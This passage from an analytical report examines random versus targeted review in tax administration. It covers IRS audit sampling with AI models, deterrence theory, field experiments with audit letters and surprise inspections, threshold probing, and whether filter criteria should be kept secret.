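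Random audits also uncover errors that an agency looking for unpaid tax would rarely see. GAO estimated from the audits for 2014 and 2015 that 65 percent of people with income from their own business reported too little of it, by about $13,500 on average, while 7.5 percent reported too much, by about $3,500. Of the 1.9 million taxpayers who reported a loss or no income, 37 percent belonged in a higher income category, so a score that relies on reported income would use the wrong figure for many of them. GAO could estimate the percentages for business owners to within 0.2 percentage points, but the average dollar amounts only to within 28 percent, probably because a few very large errors can change an average substantially.

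People who file no return can't be selected for a random audit, so the IRS must estimate their part of the tax gap from other data. The audits also don't reliably separate fraud from honest mistakes. To estimate losses from fraud, GAO had to run simulations that combined assumptions with data on known and suspected cases, the tax gap and the shadow economy. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates the loss at between $116 billion and $304 billion a year.

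Measuring errors by audit is also slow. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. For later years it has issued projections, which generally assume that people comply at the same rates as before. The IRS (2024) projected a gross tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, but such a projection can't show whether compliance has changed since the audits it is based on.

A new deduction for overtime pay shows how much this delay can matter. About 25 million filers had claimed it by mid-April 2026. Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* that this was far more than her institute had estimated would benefit, which raised concerns about errors. Congress will have no reliable data on these claims before the deduction expires at the end of 2028.

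The IRS had planned to update its tax gap figures in fall 2025. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, argues that the update would provide a baseline for judging the effects of new tax laws and staff cuts. It was still missing on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. (The $606 billion is what remains of the $696 billion after late payments and enforcement.)

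### Letting a model shape the sample

The first sample, for tax year 2001, contained about 45,000 returns. From 2006 to 2015 the IRS drew roughly 12,500 to 14,200 a year and combined three years for each estimate. Since then it has usually drawn 4,000 or fewer a year, and it attributes the reduction to declining resources.

To get more out of fewer audits, the IRS began using AI models to select part of the sample for tax year 2019. The models score each return for the risk of error and the likely change in tax. The IRS then draws two samples:

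- For the smaller sample, of 1,500 returns, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of error, or kinds it hasn't seen recently. It then draws at random within each group, so that every return has some chance.
- For the larger sample, of 2,500, it goes back to the remaining returns and picks those with a greater likelihood of a large change in tax.

The smaller sample can support an estimate for all taxpayers, much as the traditional sample can. The larger sample is closer to targeted review, although the IRS counts both as part of its research program.

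GAO mainly criticized the IRS for not fully documenting the models. Several key documents were still drafts, one conflicted with others, and even together they would not have enabled an analyst to run or update the models. GAO also found that the IRS had no written plan for evaluating the new method. The IRS had sensibly run the old and new methods side by side for 2019, but it then dropped the old one without waiting for the results.

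The IRS planned to compare the samples by the average change in tax and by the share of audits that resulted in no change, but it had set no targets for either. Both figures mainly reflect how productive the audits are. To judge a sample meant for measurement, the IRS would also need to know how far off the resulting estimates are likely to be.

The IRS's old random samples included more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, and the redesigned ones have included fewer than 500. Other things being equal, cutting the sample to a fifth of its size more than doubles the margin of error. IRS officials told GAO that they were exploring ways to add results from ordinary audits. This would enlarge the sample but bring back the selective labels problem, unless the IRS can correct for how it chose those returns for audit.

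The IRS has since finished documenting how the models work and when to update them, according to the list of recommendations that accompanies GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). Officials said in May 2025 that they had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities. The IRS also wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024, but GAO considers it incomplete.

### One rule for revenue and measurement

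Random and targeted audits require the same examiners. Henderson and colleagues, a group that included IRS staff, tested whether a single selection rule could serve the purposes of both. They used the random audits for 2006 to 2014 and treated the audited returns as the whole population. Each year, a rule could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns. The rule was given the amount of tax each audit had added only after a year's delay. It also had to estimate the average for all returns, including those it had not selected. They repeated the test 20 times with different subsets of the data.

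The simplest rule is to let a model predict the extra tax from each return and always select the highest predictions. A mixed rule makes some of its selections at random instead. The researchers' own method, adaptive bin sampling, makes high predictions more likely to be selected without shutting out low ones:

1. A model predicts how much tax an audit of each return would add.
2. A formula exaggerates or flattens the differences between the predictions. One setting controls how strongly the rule favors high ones.
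3. The rule sorts the returns into bins with similar values and gives bins with higher average values a higher probability.
4. It draws a bin, then draws a return at random within that bin, and repeats this until it has used up the budget.

The rule can also reserve some audits for the highest predictions and set a minimum selection probability for every bin to prevent extreme weights. Because the selection probabilities are known, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator applies.

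In the table, bias is the average error of the estimates, and spread is their standard deviation, both over the 20 runs.

| Selection rule | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mixed, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
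| Mixed, estimate from random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, lower-spread setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive bin sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and the difference between it and the highest-predictions rule could be due to chance. Its estimates were almost exactly right on average, but they had a spread of 24.5 percent, so an estimate from a single run was typically off by about a quarter, compared with 15 percent for a purely random sample. The mixed rule with the model's estimate was the most accurate when bias and spread are combined, with a typical error of around 10 percent.

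Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many government purposes. They have a point, because more audits reduce the spread of an unbiased estimate, but a biased model can keep being wrong in the same direction, and the office can't tell by how much without a random sample to compare it with. An office that only wants a rough idea of whether errors are increasing might still reasonably prefer the mixed rule.

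The experiment's conditions also favored the rule that selected only the highest predictions. Because the model made mistakes, this rule selected many ordinary returns for audit, which provided some of the variety that random selection provides. The researchers warn that this variety may not be enough with a larger population and budget.

### What random reviews cost

Each random review uses time that a reviewer could have spent on a more promising case. In the IRS experiment, purely random selection found less than a third as much tax as selecting the returns with the highest predictions. More than half of the random audits added less than $200 in tax, which the researchers counted as no change, so these audits mostly took up compliant people's time and worried them.

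*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) provides even stronger evidence for this objection, because it tested random inspections in the field. The experiment, run with an environmental regulator in India, doubled the inspection rate for one group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The factories complied only slightly better. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When it could choose, the regulator visited half the factories less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

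The researchers built a model of the regulator's behavior and used the experiment to estimate its main parameters. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned led to three times more pollution reduction than the same number of random ones. These results suggest that an agency switching from targeted to random inspections would accept more pollution in exchange for better statistics. People who live next to a dirty factory may see little value in a more accurate estimate of average emissions, especially if they already know which factory is the dirtiest.

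Random selection lets the office estimate how many errors it has missed, even though a good filter could find more errors with the same effort. In the example of a million decisions, 18,000 random reviews find only 180 errors, but from those the office can estimate that there are roughly 8,800 others it has not found. It could not make that estimate from the errors the filter finds, however many there are. The office can use the estimate to decide whether to change the filter, whether to hire more reviewers or whether the remaining errors are too minor to bother with.

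In the Indian experiment, Duflo and colleagues relied on the random inspections to help work out how much the regulator's judgment was worth. They also found that the regulator had poor information on pollution, despite its success in targeting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The regulator could hardly have learned this from its own inspections, which were concentrated on the plants it already suspected.

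The reply supports reviewing a limited share of cases at random but gives no reason to replace targeted review altogether. If the simulated averages applied to every inspection, switching a tenth of inspections from targeted to random selection would lose about 7 percent of the pollution reduction. The real loss would probably be smaller, since a sensible regulator would give up its least promising targeted visits first. In a large system, the random share can be much lower than a tenth, because the precision of the error estimate depends on the number of random reviews and hardly at all on the total number of decisions.

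But the measurement is worth its cost only if someone acts on it. Sole proprietors, people who run an unincorporated business alone, account for $80 billion of the tax gap, the largest single item in individual underreporting. Yet GAO found that the IRS's plan for spending tens of billions of dollars in new funding did not address them. Johnson reports that the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has since questioned the usefulness of the estimates before Congress and wants to know how much of the gap is "addressable". That is a fair question, and the IRS will need recent random audits to answer it.

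## Unpredictable review: deterrence and learning by those under review

Random reviews may also prevent some errors. People who can't tell whether an official will read their return have a reason not to cheat, and the German tax administration adopted its 2 percent draw partly to make the filter unpredictable. The effect of such a draw depends on how people react to a small risk of review and on whether they can find out which returns are more likely to be reviewed.

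### Unpredictable, random and secret

Review is unpredictable if the party under review cannot tell, while preparing a case, whether a human reviewer will examine it. This depends on what the party knows, so a filter that is unpredictable to someone filing for the first time can be quite predictable to a tax adviser who has dealt with it for years.

Random selection is predictable if people learn the result before they act. Suppose a tax office draws 2 percent of taxpayers by lot and publishes their names before anyone files. The draw is fair, but the people on the list will be careful and the other 98 percent will know they needn't be. If the office holds the draw after the filing deadline instead, it can publish the odds and the method, and taxpayers still can't tell when they file whose returns will be selected.

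A secret rule can also become predictable once people learn it. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Danish tax administration's computer flagged returns by fixed rules with no random element. A taxpayer who knew the rules could therefore have been sure of avoiding a flag. Those who were flagged would still have faced some uncertainty, because an examiner decided whether to audit each flagged return, partly from local knowledge.

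### The deterrence condition

The standard economic model of tax evasion, which Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972, treats evasion as a bet. Take a taxpayer who is thinking of evading €1,000 in tax. If nobody detects it, she ends up €1,000 better off than if she had been honest. If the office detects it, she pays the €1,000 after all, plus a fine of f times that amount. With q as the probability of detection, her average gain per euro of evaded tax is

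(1 − q) − q × f = 1 − q(1 + f)

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, will evade as long as this is above zero. The threat therefore deters her only if

q > 1 / (1 + f)

| Fine, as a multiple of the evaded tax | Detection probability must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 77% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 2% |

If a 2 percent random draw is the only threat, the fine must be more than 49 times the tax evaded, even if reviewers find every error. The probability q is the chance of selection times the reviewer detection rate, so if officials find only half the errors in the returns they examine, q falls to 1 percent and the fine must exceed 99 times the tax. Few people would think €49,000 a fair penalty for inflating deductions to save €1,000 in tax, especially since some of the people fined would have made an honest mistake. Danish officials rarely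 imposed fines because they found it hard to tell mistakes from fraud.

The condition changes if evading more also makes detection more likely. In the version that Kleven and colleagues use, a taxpayer who hides one more euro also increases the risk on every euro she has already hidden. She then keeps going only as long as

q < 1 / [(1 + f)(1 + ε)]

where ε is the percentage by which the detection probability rises when the hidden amount rises by 1 percent. If the fine equals the evaded tax and ε is 4, she stops when q reaches 10 percent instead of 50.

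A risk filter can produce this effect because it is more likely to flag a large discrepancy than a small one. With random selection, ε is close to zero because a taxpayer's entries don't affect the draw, though a reviewer may notice a large error more easily than a small one. This independence from the entries protects random selection from gaming but also makes it a weak deterrent. Under a 2 percent draw, someone who has already decided to cheat has almost no reason to cheat less.

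### Why people pay when the odds favor cheating

The simple model predicts far more evasion than tax offices find. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) reports that the model predicts firms in Uruguay would evade all of their value added tax (VAT) at any reasonable level of risk aversion. The estimated evasion rate is about 26 percent.

Tax offices can check many figures without an audit. In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds reported about 95 percent of all income directly to the tax administration, whose computers compared it with the returns. Anyone who left out part of a salary was almost certain to be caught. When officials thoroughly audited a random sample of taxpayers, they found that people had evaded tax on only 0.3 percent of this income, but on 37 percent of the income that only taxpayers reported. The true gap is probably larger, since auditors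 miss more of the income that leaves no trail. Kleven and colleagues conclude that most Danes who comply do so because they have little opportunity to cheat. Random audits therefore add hardly any deterrence for wages that employers have already reported, so any deterrence they do add must apply to the small share of income that only taxpayers report.

People also overestimate the risk of an audit. Owners of Uruguayan firms who had received no information about audit rates put the chance of one within three years at 40.7 percent on average, when it was actually 11.7 percent. Owners whose firms had recently been audited put it even higher, at 63.9 percent. But these beliefs can't fully explain why firms pay their taxes. At a probability of 40.7 percent, the fine would have to exceed about 1.5 times the evaded tax to deter a risk-neutral owner, and the owners correctly believed it was about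 0.3 times. Many people may think evasion is wrong. In a survey from the early 2010s, 77 percent of Uruguayans said it was never justifiable.

Filing repeatedly doesn't make tax evasion less favorable if each discovery costs the filer only that year's tax and fine. Someone who files for 50 years with a 2 percent chance of selection each year has a 64 percent chance of being selected at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), but her expected gain from evading in any one year stays the same.

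The fine needed to deter is smaller if reviewers can go back to earlier returns. Audits in Uruguay cover the previous three years, so each return is exposed to about three years of audits. With a 2 percent annual draw, that would raise the chance that an audit covers a given return to 5.9 percent. If officials could look back ten years, the chance would be 18 percent, and a fine of about 4.5 times the tax would be enough to deter. That is still severe, but much closer to what a legislature might accept than 49 times the tax.

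### Announcing an audit by letter

Experiments with letters test whether people respond to the risk of an audit. In 1995, 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers in the US state of Minnesota learned by letter that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) compared them with taxpayers who had received no letter. Among people on low and middle incomes, those who received the letter increased their tax payments relative to those who didn't. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade. It was not statistically significant among people who had no income from self-employment or farming and didn't pay estimated tax in advance.

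High earners who got the letter reported much less tax relative to the control group. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), an earlier version of the study, suggested that such taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects an examiner to push the figure up has a reason to start low. But Kleven and colleagues point out that the decline among the highest earners was not statistically significant, so the finding may be partly due to chance.

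The Danish experiment was much larger and had two stages. In 2007, the tax administration took a random sample of about 42,800 people and assigned some of them to a thorough, unannounced audit and the others to no audit, even if the computer flagged their returns. The following year, it divided the employees in both groups into three. It sent the first third a letter saying it would certainly audit their next return, sent the second a letter saying it would audit half the people in their group, and sent the last third no letter.

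The letters went out about a month before the filing deadline. The administration had already sent everyone a return with the reported figures filled in, so the researchers could count how many people changed them. Without a letter, 13.4 percent of employees changed their reported net income. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all the additional changes were upward. Threatening a 50 percent chance of an audit increased the share of people who corrected their income upward by about 1 point, and threatening a certain audit increased it by about 2.

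These effects are small for such drastic threats, partly because employers already report most of their employees' income. Many employees may also have doubted that an auditor would find the rest.

The earlier audits had a clearer effect on amounts. Audited taxpayers' reported income rose by 2,554 kroner (about $490) more from one year to the next than that of unaudited taxpayers. That is 45 percent of the average amount the audits had uncovered. Almost all of the increase was in income that only the taxpayers could report.

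This effect may have depended on taxpayers not knowing why they were audited. The Danish administration did not tell them they had been selected at random, so they could conclude that it had noticed something. The United States did tell people in its older random audits that selection was random, and someone who knows this learns little about how well the office can spot evasion. An office that tells people it selected them at random may therefore deter less evasion with each random review.

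#### Fear without calculation in Uruguay

Bérgolo and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether firms respond to the probability of an audit itself. In 2015, 20,440 small and medium-sized firms received letters from Uruguay's tax authority. One group got a letter with general information. Another got the same letter plus the probability of an audit within three years and the average penalty. The authority calculated both numbers for each letter from a random sample of 50 similar firms, so the stated probability varied between 2 and 25 percent without any letter being false.

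Firms that got the numbers paid 7.0 percent more VAT over the next year than firms that got the general letter. In the second year the effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. A message about the schools and patrol cars that unpaid taxes could fund raised payments by 5.1 percent in the first year, but that effect was gone by the second year.

The stated probability made no measurable difference. Firms that read 2 percent responded about as strongly as firms that read 25 percent. In a survey nine months later, owners who had received the numbers put the risk of an audit at 35.2 percent, compared with 40.7 percent among owners who had not. The letter had apparently reduced their overestimates of the risk while getting them to pay more. But firms that started paying more may also have had good reason to expect fewer audits, so the survey alone doesn't prove that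 the letter corrected their estimates. The researchers concluded that news of audits frightens owners into paying without any calculation, much as a scarecrow frightens birds.

The authority directly threatened a separate group of high-risk firms, telling half that they faced a 25 percent chance of an audit in the next year and the other half that they faced a 50 percent chance. The estimate implies that the second half paid roughly 5 percent more VAT, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weaker evidence that probability doesn't matter than the result for the first letters, because an extra 5 percent would be almost as large as the effect of those letters. But it is far less than the standard model of a calculating firm predicts for a 25-point increase in audit risk. In the researchers' preferred version of that model, VAT payments rise by about 4.5 percent for every additional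 percentage point of risk.

The Danish and Uruguayan results are compatible if people react strongly to learning that audits are real, weakly to differences between moderate probabilities, and more strongly again when an audit becomes certain. If so, an office gains little deterrence from slightly increasing the share of cases it selects at random. When Rhineland-Palatinate cut its share from 3 to 2 percent, it probably lost more precision than deterrence.

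The results are also relevant to the worry that publishing a low audit rate would encourage cheating. The Uruguayan authority told thousands of owners that their risk of audit was much lower than they thought, and they paid more tax. But they learned this from an official letter about audits and penalties, and might have reacted differently to the same number in a newspaper.

### When to announce what reviewers will check

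If people do calculate, an office with few reviewers can sometimes do better by announcing what it will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, illustrates this with police on a road. Suppose ten officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding is $200. If drivers don't know where the officers are, speeding on any mile carries a 10 percent chance of a fine, or $20 on average. A driver who gains $10 per mile from speeding will slow down everywhere, while one who gains $30 will speed everywhere.

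Now suppose the police announce which ten miles they are watching. Both drivers slow down there and speed on the other 90 miles. Hiding the officers therefore works much better against the first driver, and announcing their positions works better against the second. If hidden officers would deter no one, announcing their positions slows drivers on those ten miles without losing any deterrence elsewhere.

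Lazear's main concern was school tests. For students who find learning hard, he recommends announcing exactly what the test will cover, because they would not study at all if it could cover anything in the subject. More able students do better when they are told less precisely what will be tested, since they will then study more widely.

The same reasoning applies to tax returns. Suppose there are ten kinds of deduction, the fine equals the evaded tax, and officials find every error they look for. To deter evasion, the chance of detection must then exceed 50 percent. If the office has time to check only one kind of deduction on each return and picks it secretly at random, each kind has a 10 percent chance of being checked, which deters no evader who weighs the odds. If it instead announces that it will check home offices on every return, it deters false claims for home offices. If it has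 time to check six kinds, it should pick them secretly at random, because each kind then has a 60 percent chance of being checked, which is enough to deter false claims for all ten.

By this argument, a tax office with ordinary fines and a 2 percent random share should clearly announce its checks. Matching returns against employers' reports is in effect an announced check on every wage, and it works extremely well. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, reach the related conclusion that police who want to minimize crime can sometimes do better with occasional periods of intense surveillance than with the same modest level all the time.

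There are two reasons for caution before applying this to taxes. First, compliance depends on the risk people believe they face. Owners who think they have a 40 percent chance of an audit may comply everywhere, but if they saw a list of what the office checks, they would know where they are safe. Second, a taxpayer can often move a false claim to a place where nobody looks. An employee who knows that officials check home offices can claim more for work equipment instead, whereas drivers can't add the speed they give up on one mile to the next. Announcing checks is safest where people can't easily relabel what is under review.

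### Inspections in Chilean fish markets

An experiment in Chile directly compared predictable with unpredictable inspections. Every September, the government bans fishing and selling Pacific hake, a popular and badly overfished species, while it reproduces. Vendors sell fish at street markets, moving together between neighborhoods in groups called circuits. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to randomize inspections across 106 circuits during the 2015 ban. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and had to pay a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

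The service inspected 39 circuits on a fixed schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. It inspected another 44 on days that the researchers varied at random, with the same number of visits a week. It did not inspect the remaining 23. Some inspected circuits got one visit a week and others got more. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent trained surveyors who posed as customers and asked for hake, even if there was none on display.

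| Inspections | Change in the share of stalls selling hake, relative to circuits with no inspections |
|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6.0 percentage points |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 percentage points |
| High frequency | −7.0 percentage points |
| Low frequency | −16.2 percentage points |

The unpredictable schedule had about three times the effect of the predictable one, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036). The effect of the predictable schedule could be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also argue that frequent inspections backfired, but the evidence for this is weak, since a difference this large between high and low frequency could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28).

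Rough arithmetic suggests why surprise inspections worked for hake, although the deterrence condition makes them look unpromising for taxes. A vendor who works four days a week and earns $200 in two weeks makes about $25 a day. One surprise visit a week gives each working day a 25 percent chance of an inspection, so with a $200 fine, the expected fine for selling hake is $50 a day, twice her daily earnings. On a fixed schedule, she risks a fine only on the day the inspector comes. In Lazear's terms, the threat was strong enough to deter vendors everywhere even when hidden, so the service was right to hide the schedule. Had the fine been $30, one surprise visit a week would have cost her only $7.50 a day on average, and a fixed schedule might have worked better.

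Vendors learned when inspectors came, and sold more hake in markets and on weekdays where they had not met one. This part of the evidence is not experimental, because the fisheries service chose which market within a circuit to visit. Vendors also learned how to pass an inspection. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were much less likely to fine these vendors, many of whom admitted to the surveyors that the fish was fresh.

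By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding it or passing it off as frozen, as were virtually all vendors who still sold it after four inspections. In circuits with no inspections nearby, the surveyors saw neither trick. Enforcement reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 17.8 points, but when the researchers included hidden and supposedly frozen hake, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. An agency that relied on its inspectors' observations would have overestimated how well the inspections worked.

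Surprise helps only with the first kind of learning. A vendor who has just met an inspector expects more visits, but she has also seen where he looks. In the researchers' model, frequent visits reduce sales faster at first, then do worse for a while as vendors learn to evade inspectors, and do better again in the long run. The ban lasts only a month, so the experiment could not test the long-run prediction. A tax office faces the same problem if officials always accept the same explanation for a high mileage claim, because even perfectly random selection won't deter someone who knows which explanation works.

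Unpredictable inspections also cost more, because inspectors must be on call for longer. The researchers tested a cheaper alternative, a campaign of letters, flyers and posters asking consumers not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales by about 13 percentage points, and vendors in places that had only the campaign did not hide or freeze their fish.

### How many answers it takes to find a threshold

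People who face a risk filter can learn from which of their cases reach a reviewer. Deliberately varying cases to infer the criteria is called probing. *Carnival Booth* (2002), a study of airport security by Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, showed that a fixed profile can become less effective than random searches when people can test it repeatedly.

Suppose a filter escalates every claim above a secret threshold, which is one of 1,024 possible values. Each claim's outcome, escalated or not, can rule out half of the remaining values. Ten outcomes are enough to find the threshold, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A range a thousand times larger would require only ten more.

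A random share does little to prevent this, because it produces a misleading answer only when the draw escalates a claim that the filter would have passed. At 2 percent, the chance that all ten answers are accurate is at least 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. Even at 20 percent, it would be at least 11 percent, and a second try would expose many of the misleading answers. The German draw therefore means no one can be certain of avoiding review, but it does not hide the threshold.

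The number of answers a party can get matters much more. An employee who files one return a year gets one answer a year, so she would need ten years to locate a single threshold. By then the administration may well have changed it. She may also have moved house or changed jobs, which affects how the filter treats her figures. An adviser with many clients can get thousands of answers in one filing season. Users of AI systems who can submit one request after another are closer to the adviser than to the employee.

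The adviser can learn a threshold without being dishonest or even experimenting. If officials have questioned dozens of her clients' claims above a certain sum and almost none below it, she will notice. According to Kleven and colleagues, professional tax preparers adjust the risk of an audit to what their clients want by deciding how aggressively to reduce the tax. The answers she gets are less tidy than those in the example, because clients differ and the German filter also uses the previous year's figures. A filter with 50 separate thresholds would require about 500 answers instead of ten, which is still few for a large practice. Thresholds that depend on one another are harder to work out.

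An office can make its answers less informative. In Denmark, examiners contacted taxpayers only if they thought they could find hidden income or unjustified deductions, so people whose returns passed an audit usually never heard of it. A tax adviser could not tell a return that the filter had passed from one that an examiner had read and accepted. But she could still see which claims went through, which is more useful to someone who only wants a false claim to succeed.

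The office can also change the threshold from year to year, so that what people learned last season is out of date. Or it can replace the sharp threshold with a chance of escalation that rises gradually with the size of the claim, for instance from 10 percent at €500 to 90 percent at €1,500. An adviser could eventually learn these odds too, but she would not find a sum just below which false claims are safe. Each additional euro claimed would also increase the risk of review, which does not happen with a purely random draw. The drawback is that officials would have to read some small claims and leave some large ones unread.

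When people know a threshold, some arrange their figures around it. Kleven and colleagues found almost five times as many self-employed Danes at one published income level, where the tax rate rises sharply, as in the neighboring income bands. Audits removed part of this cluster, so some of it came from misreporting and the rest mostly from legal planning. A tax office can look for a similar cluster just below its own secret threshold. Claims can also cluster at a round number for innocent reasons, so a cluster alone doesn't prove that anyone has learned the rule. But if 50,000 claims lie just below the threshold, a 2 percent random draw sends about 1,000 of them to officials, who can check whether they contain more errors than claims further down.

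## Secret criteria and how outsiders can check them

A tax adviser with enough clients can work out a threshold from the claims that officials question, so secrecy protects a filter less than it seems to. And if no outsider knows the criteria, none can check whether the office applies them to everyone, or whether a supposedly random draw spares an official's friends. German law bars the authorities from publishing details that could endanger lawful taxation, but it doesn't list those details, and some would help someone who wants to cheat much more than others.

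### What an office can hide, and from whom

| What the office could hide | What someone who wants to avoid review could do with it |
|---|---|
| That a filter exists | Almost nothing, since most people assume there is one |
| The random share | Estimate the risk of review that remains whatever she enters |
| The features | See which entries need care |
| The weights | Work out which entry to change first |
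| The thresholds | Claim as much as possible without a flag |
| The result of the draw | Cheat safely if she learns it before filing, but do little with it afterwards |

In Germany, the statute and the audit offices' reports already make everything in the first three rows at least partly public. The thresholds are the most useful part for someone trying to cheat.

An office must also decide who may know each of these things. Officials need to know what to check, so every note they receive reveals a feature, and an official who handles hundreds of notes will soon have a good idea of the thresholds. A taxpayer who wants to contest a decision needs the reasons for it, but not the whole filter. A court needs whatever is relevant to its case. Auditors need the most, because they can't find a blind spot without seeing both the criteria and the returns that the filter passed. An office can therefore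 keep its thresholds from the public and still show them to an auditor.

### The argument for secrecy

The argument for keeping criteria secret depends on four claims:

1. People who know the criteria can use them to avoid review.
2. This does more harm than publishing the criteria would prevent.
3. The office can keep the criteria secret.
4. Someone other than the public can check the filter.

#### Knowing the criteria helps people avoid review

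*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) explains why a tax agency might worry about publishing its audit criteria. The IRS may look for signs on a return that were associated with evasion in past audits. If everyone knows the signs, evaders will remove them, and the signs will no longer predict evasion.

But some signs are hard to remove. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that people can game such systems only in a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about the criteria. Whether they can depends on how closely a feature is tied to what the office wants to know, how easily people can change the feature, and whether the change leads to a wrong decision.

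How much an employee can gain from knowing the filter's criteria depends on the entry in her tax return. She can't change the wage that her employer reports, so she gains nothing from learning that the tax office compares it with her own figure. If she learns that the filter flags people who claim both a home office and a full year of commuting, she can claim fewer trips to work, but she then loses part of her commuting deduction. If she had overstated her trips, her return is now correct. Work equipment is the easiest entry to game, because if she knows the threshold, she can invent a total just below it and the software will accept it.

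An office therefore has a good reason to hide the threshold for work equipment but little reason to hide that it matches wages. It would also need less secrecy if it relied on features that people can't easily change. For example, if shops reported purchases directly, a threshold for laptops wouldn't need to be secret, though few people would want a tax office to collect that much data.

#### Gaming does more harm than publication would prevent

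Publishing a threshold makes it available to everybody, while a leak may help only a few people. The German auditors complained that the thresholds already worked like lump sums, and publication would let anyone willing to lie use them that way. If one in ten of the 21 million employees who file returns responded by inventing €200 of expenses, false deductions would rise by about €420 million a year.

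But secrecy lets errors persist because outsiders can't see them. Researchers couldn't explain why the IRS audited Black taxpayers so much more often until they had detailed data on returns and audits. Secrecy also affects taxpayers unequally, since those who can afford an experienced adviser may know roughly where the thresholds are.

It is hard to say in general which harm is greater. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes moves and countermoves in areas such as credit scoring and hiring. An algorithm estimates something that is hard to measure, people change their behavior to get a better result, and the algorithm's owner corrects for that. The law encourages some of these moves and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy.

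Secrecy can even make decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay. Applicants can change their features at some cost, for instance by holding several credit cards, and the bank designs its rule to allow for this. If it keeps the rule secret, applicants guess the rule from what happened to other people and respond to their guess. The price of opacity is

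(error rate when applicants respond to their guess) − (error rate when they respond to the true rule)

If this is above zero, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Suppose that people with an honest score of at least 50 will repay, and that anyone can add up to 10 points with harmless tricks. The bank knows this and sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, everyone with an honest score from 50 to 59 uses the tricks to reach 60 and gets a loan. Nobody below 50 can reach 60, so the bank makes no mistakes.

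Now suppose the bank keeps the mark secret and applicants think it is 58. People with scores from 50 to 57 raise them to 58 and stop, while those with 58 or 59 do nothing. The bank rejects them all, although every one would have repaid. The applicants were wrong about only two scores, 58 and 59, but their mistake led to wrong decisions for people at ten starting scores, 50 to 59. Small errors in the guess can have large effects because people who adjust their features tend to end up right next to the boundary.

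The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy helps the bank. This can happen if the bank's rule doesn't account for gaming. If the bank had set the mark at 50 and published it, people with scores from 40 to 49, who won't repay, could have raised their scores to 50 and been accepted. If the mark were secret and they guessed 48, they would fall short and be rejected. Secrecy can still hurt a bank whose rule accounts for gaming.

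Ghalme and colleagues found in experiments, including some on a large set of real loan requests, that keeping the criteria secret can be quite harmful. Secrecy did disproportionate harm to applicants with few social connections, who can learn from fewer other people's results.

These results apply only partly to tax. The bank in the example needs good applicants to adjust their scores, whereas a tax office doesn't want anyone to tailor a return to its filter. But an honest taxpayer who guesses wrongly about what the filter flags may give up a deduction she is entitled to, to avoid questions. And an office that hides its thresholds finds it harder to predict how people will respond, because it doesn't know what they believe the thresholds are.

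#### The office can keep the criteria secret

Secrecy may be enough against ordinary employees, who get only one answer a year from the filter, but the Chaos Computer Club thought it was not enough against everyone. Neumann (2016) pointed out in *Einsatz von Risikomanagement-Systemen im Vollzug des Steuerrechts*, written evidence to the Bundestag's finance committee on the bill that introduced the German rules, that the people who build and run the system must know the criteria in detail. They could use this knowledge on their own returns or help others with theirs. He thought the criteria were unlikely to stay secret because the information could be worth so much money. Outsiders may also try to work out the criteria. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to reconstruct a secret credit-scoring formula.

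Neumann wanted the office to keep working after a leak, which requires the secret parts to be few and easy to replace. Cryptographers follow a similar principle when they publish an encryption method and keep only the key secret. A tax office could publish which kinds of claims it checks and how it combines them, and keep only the current thresholds secret. If the thresholds leaked, the office could change them without rebuilding the filter.

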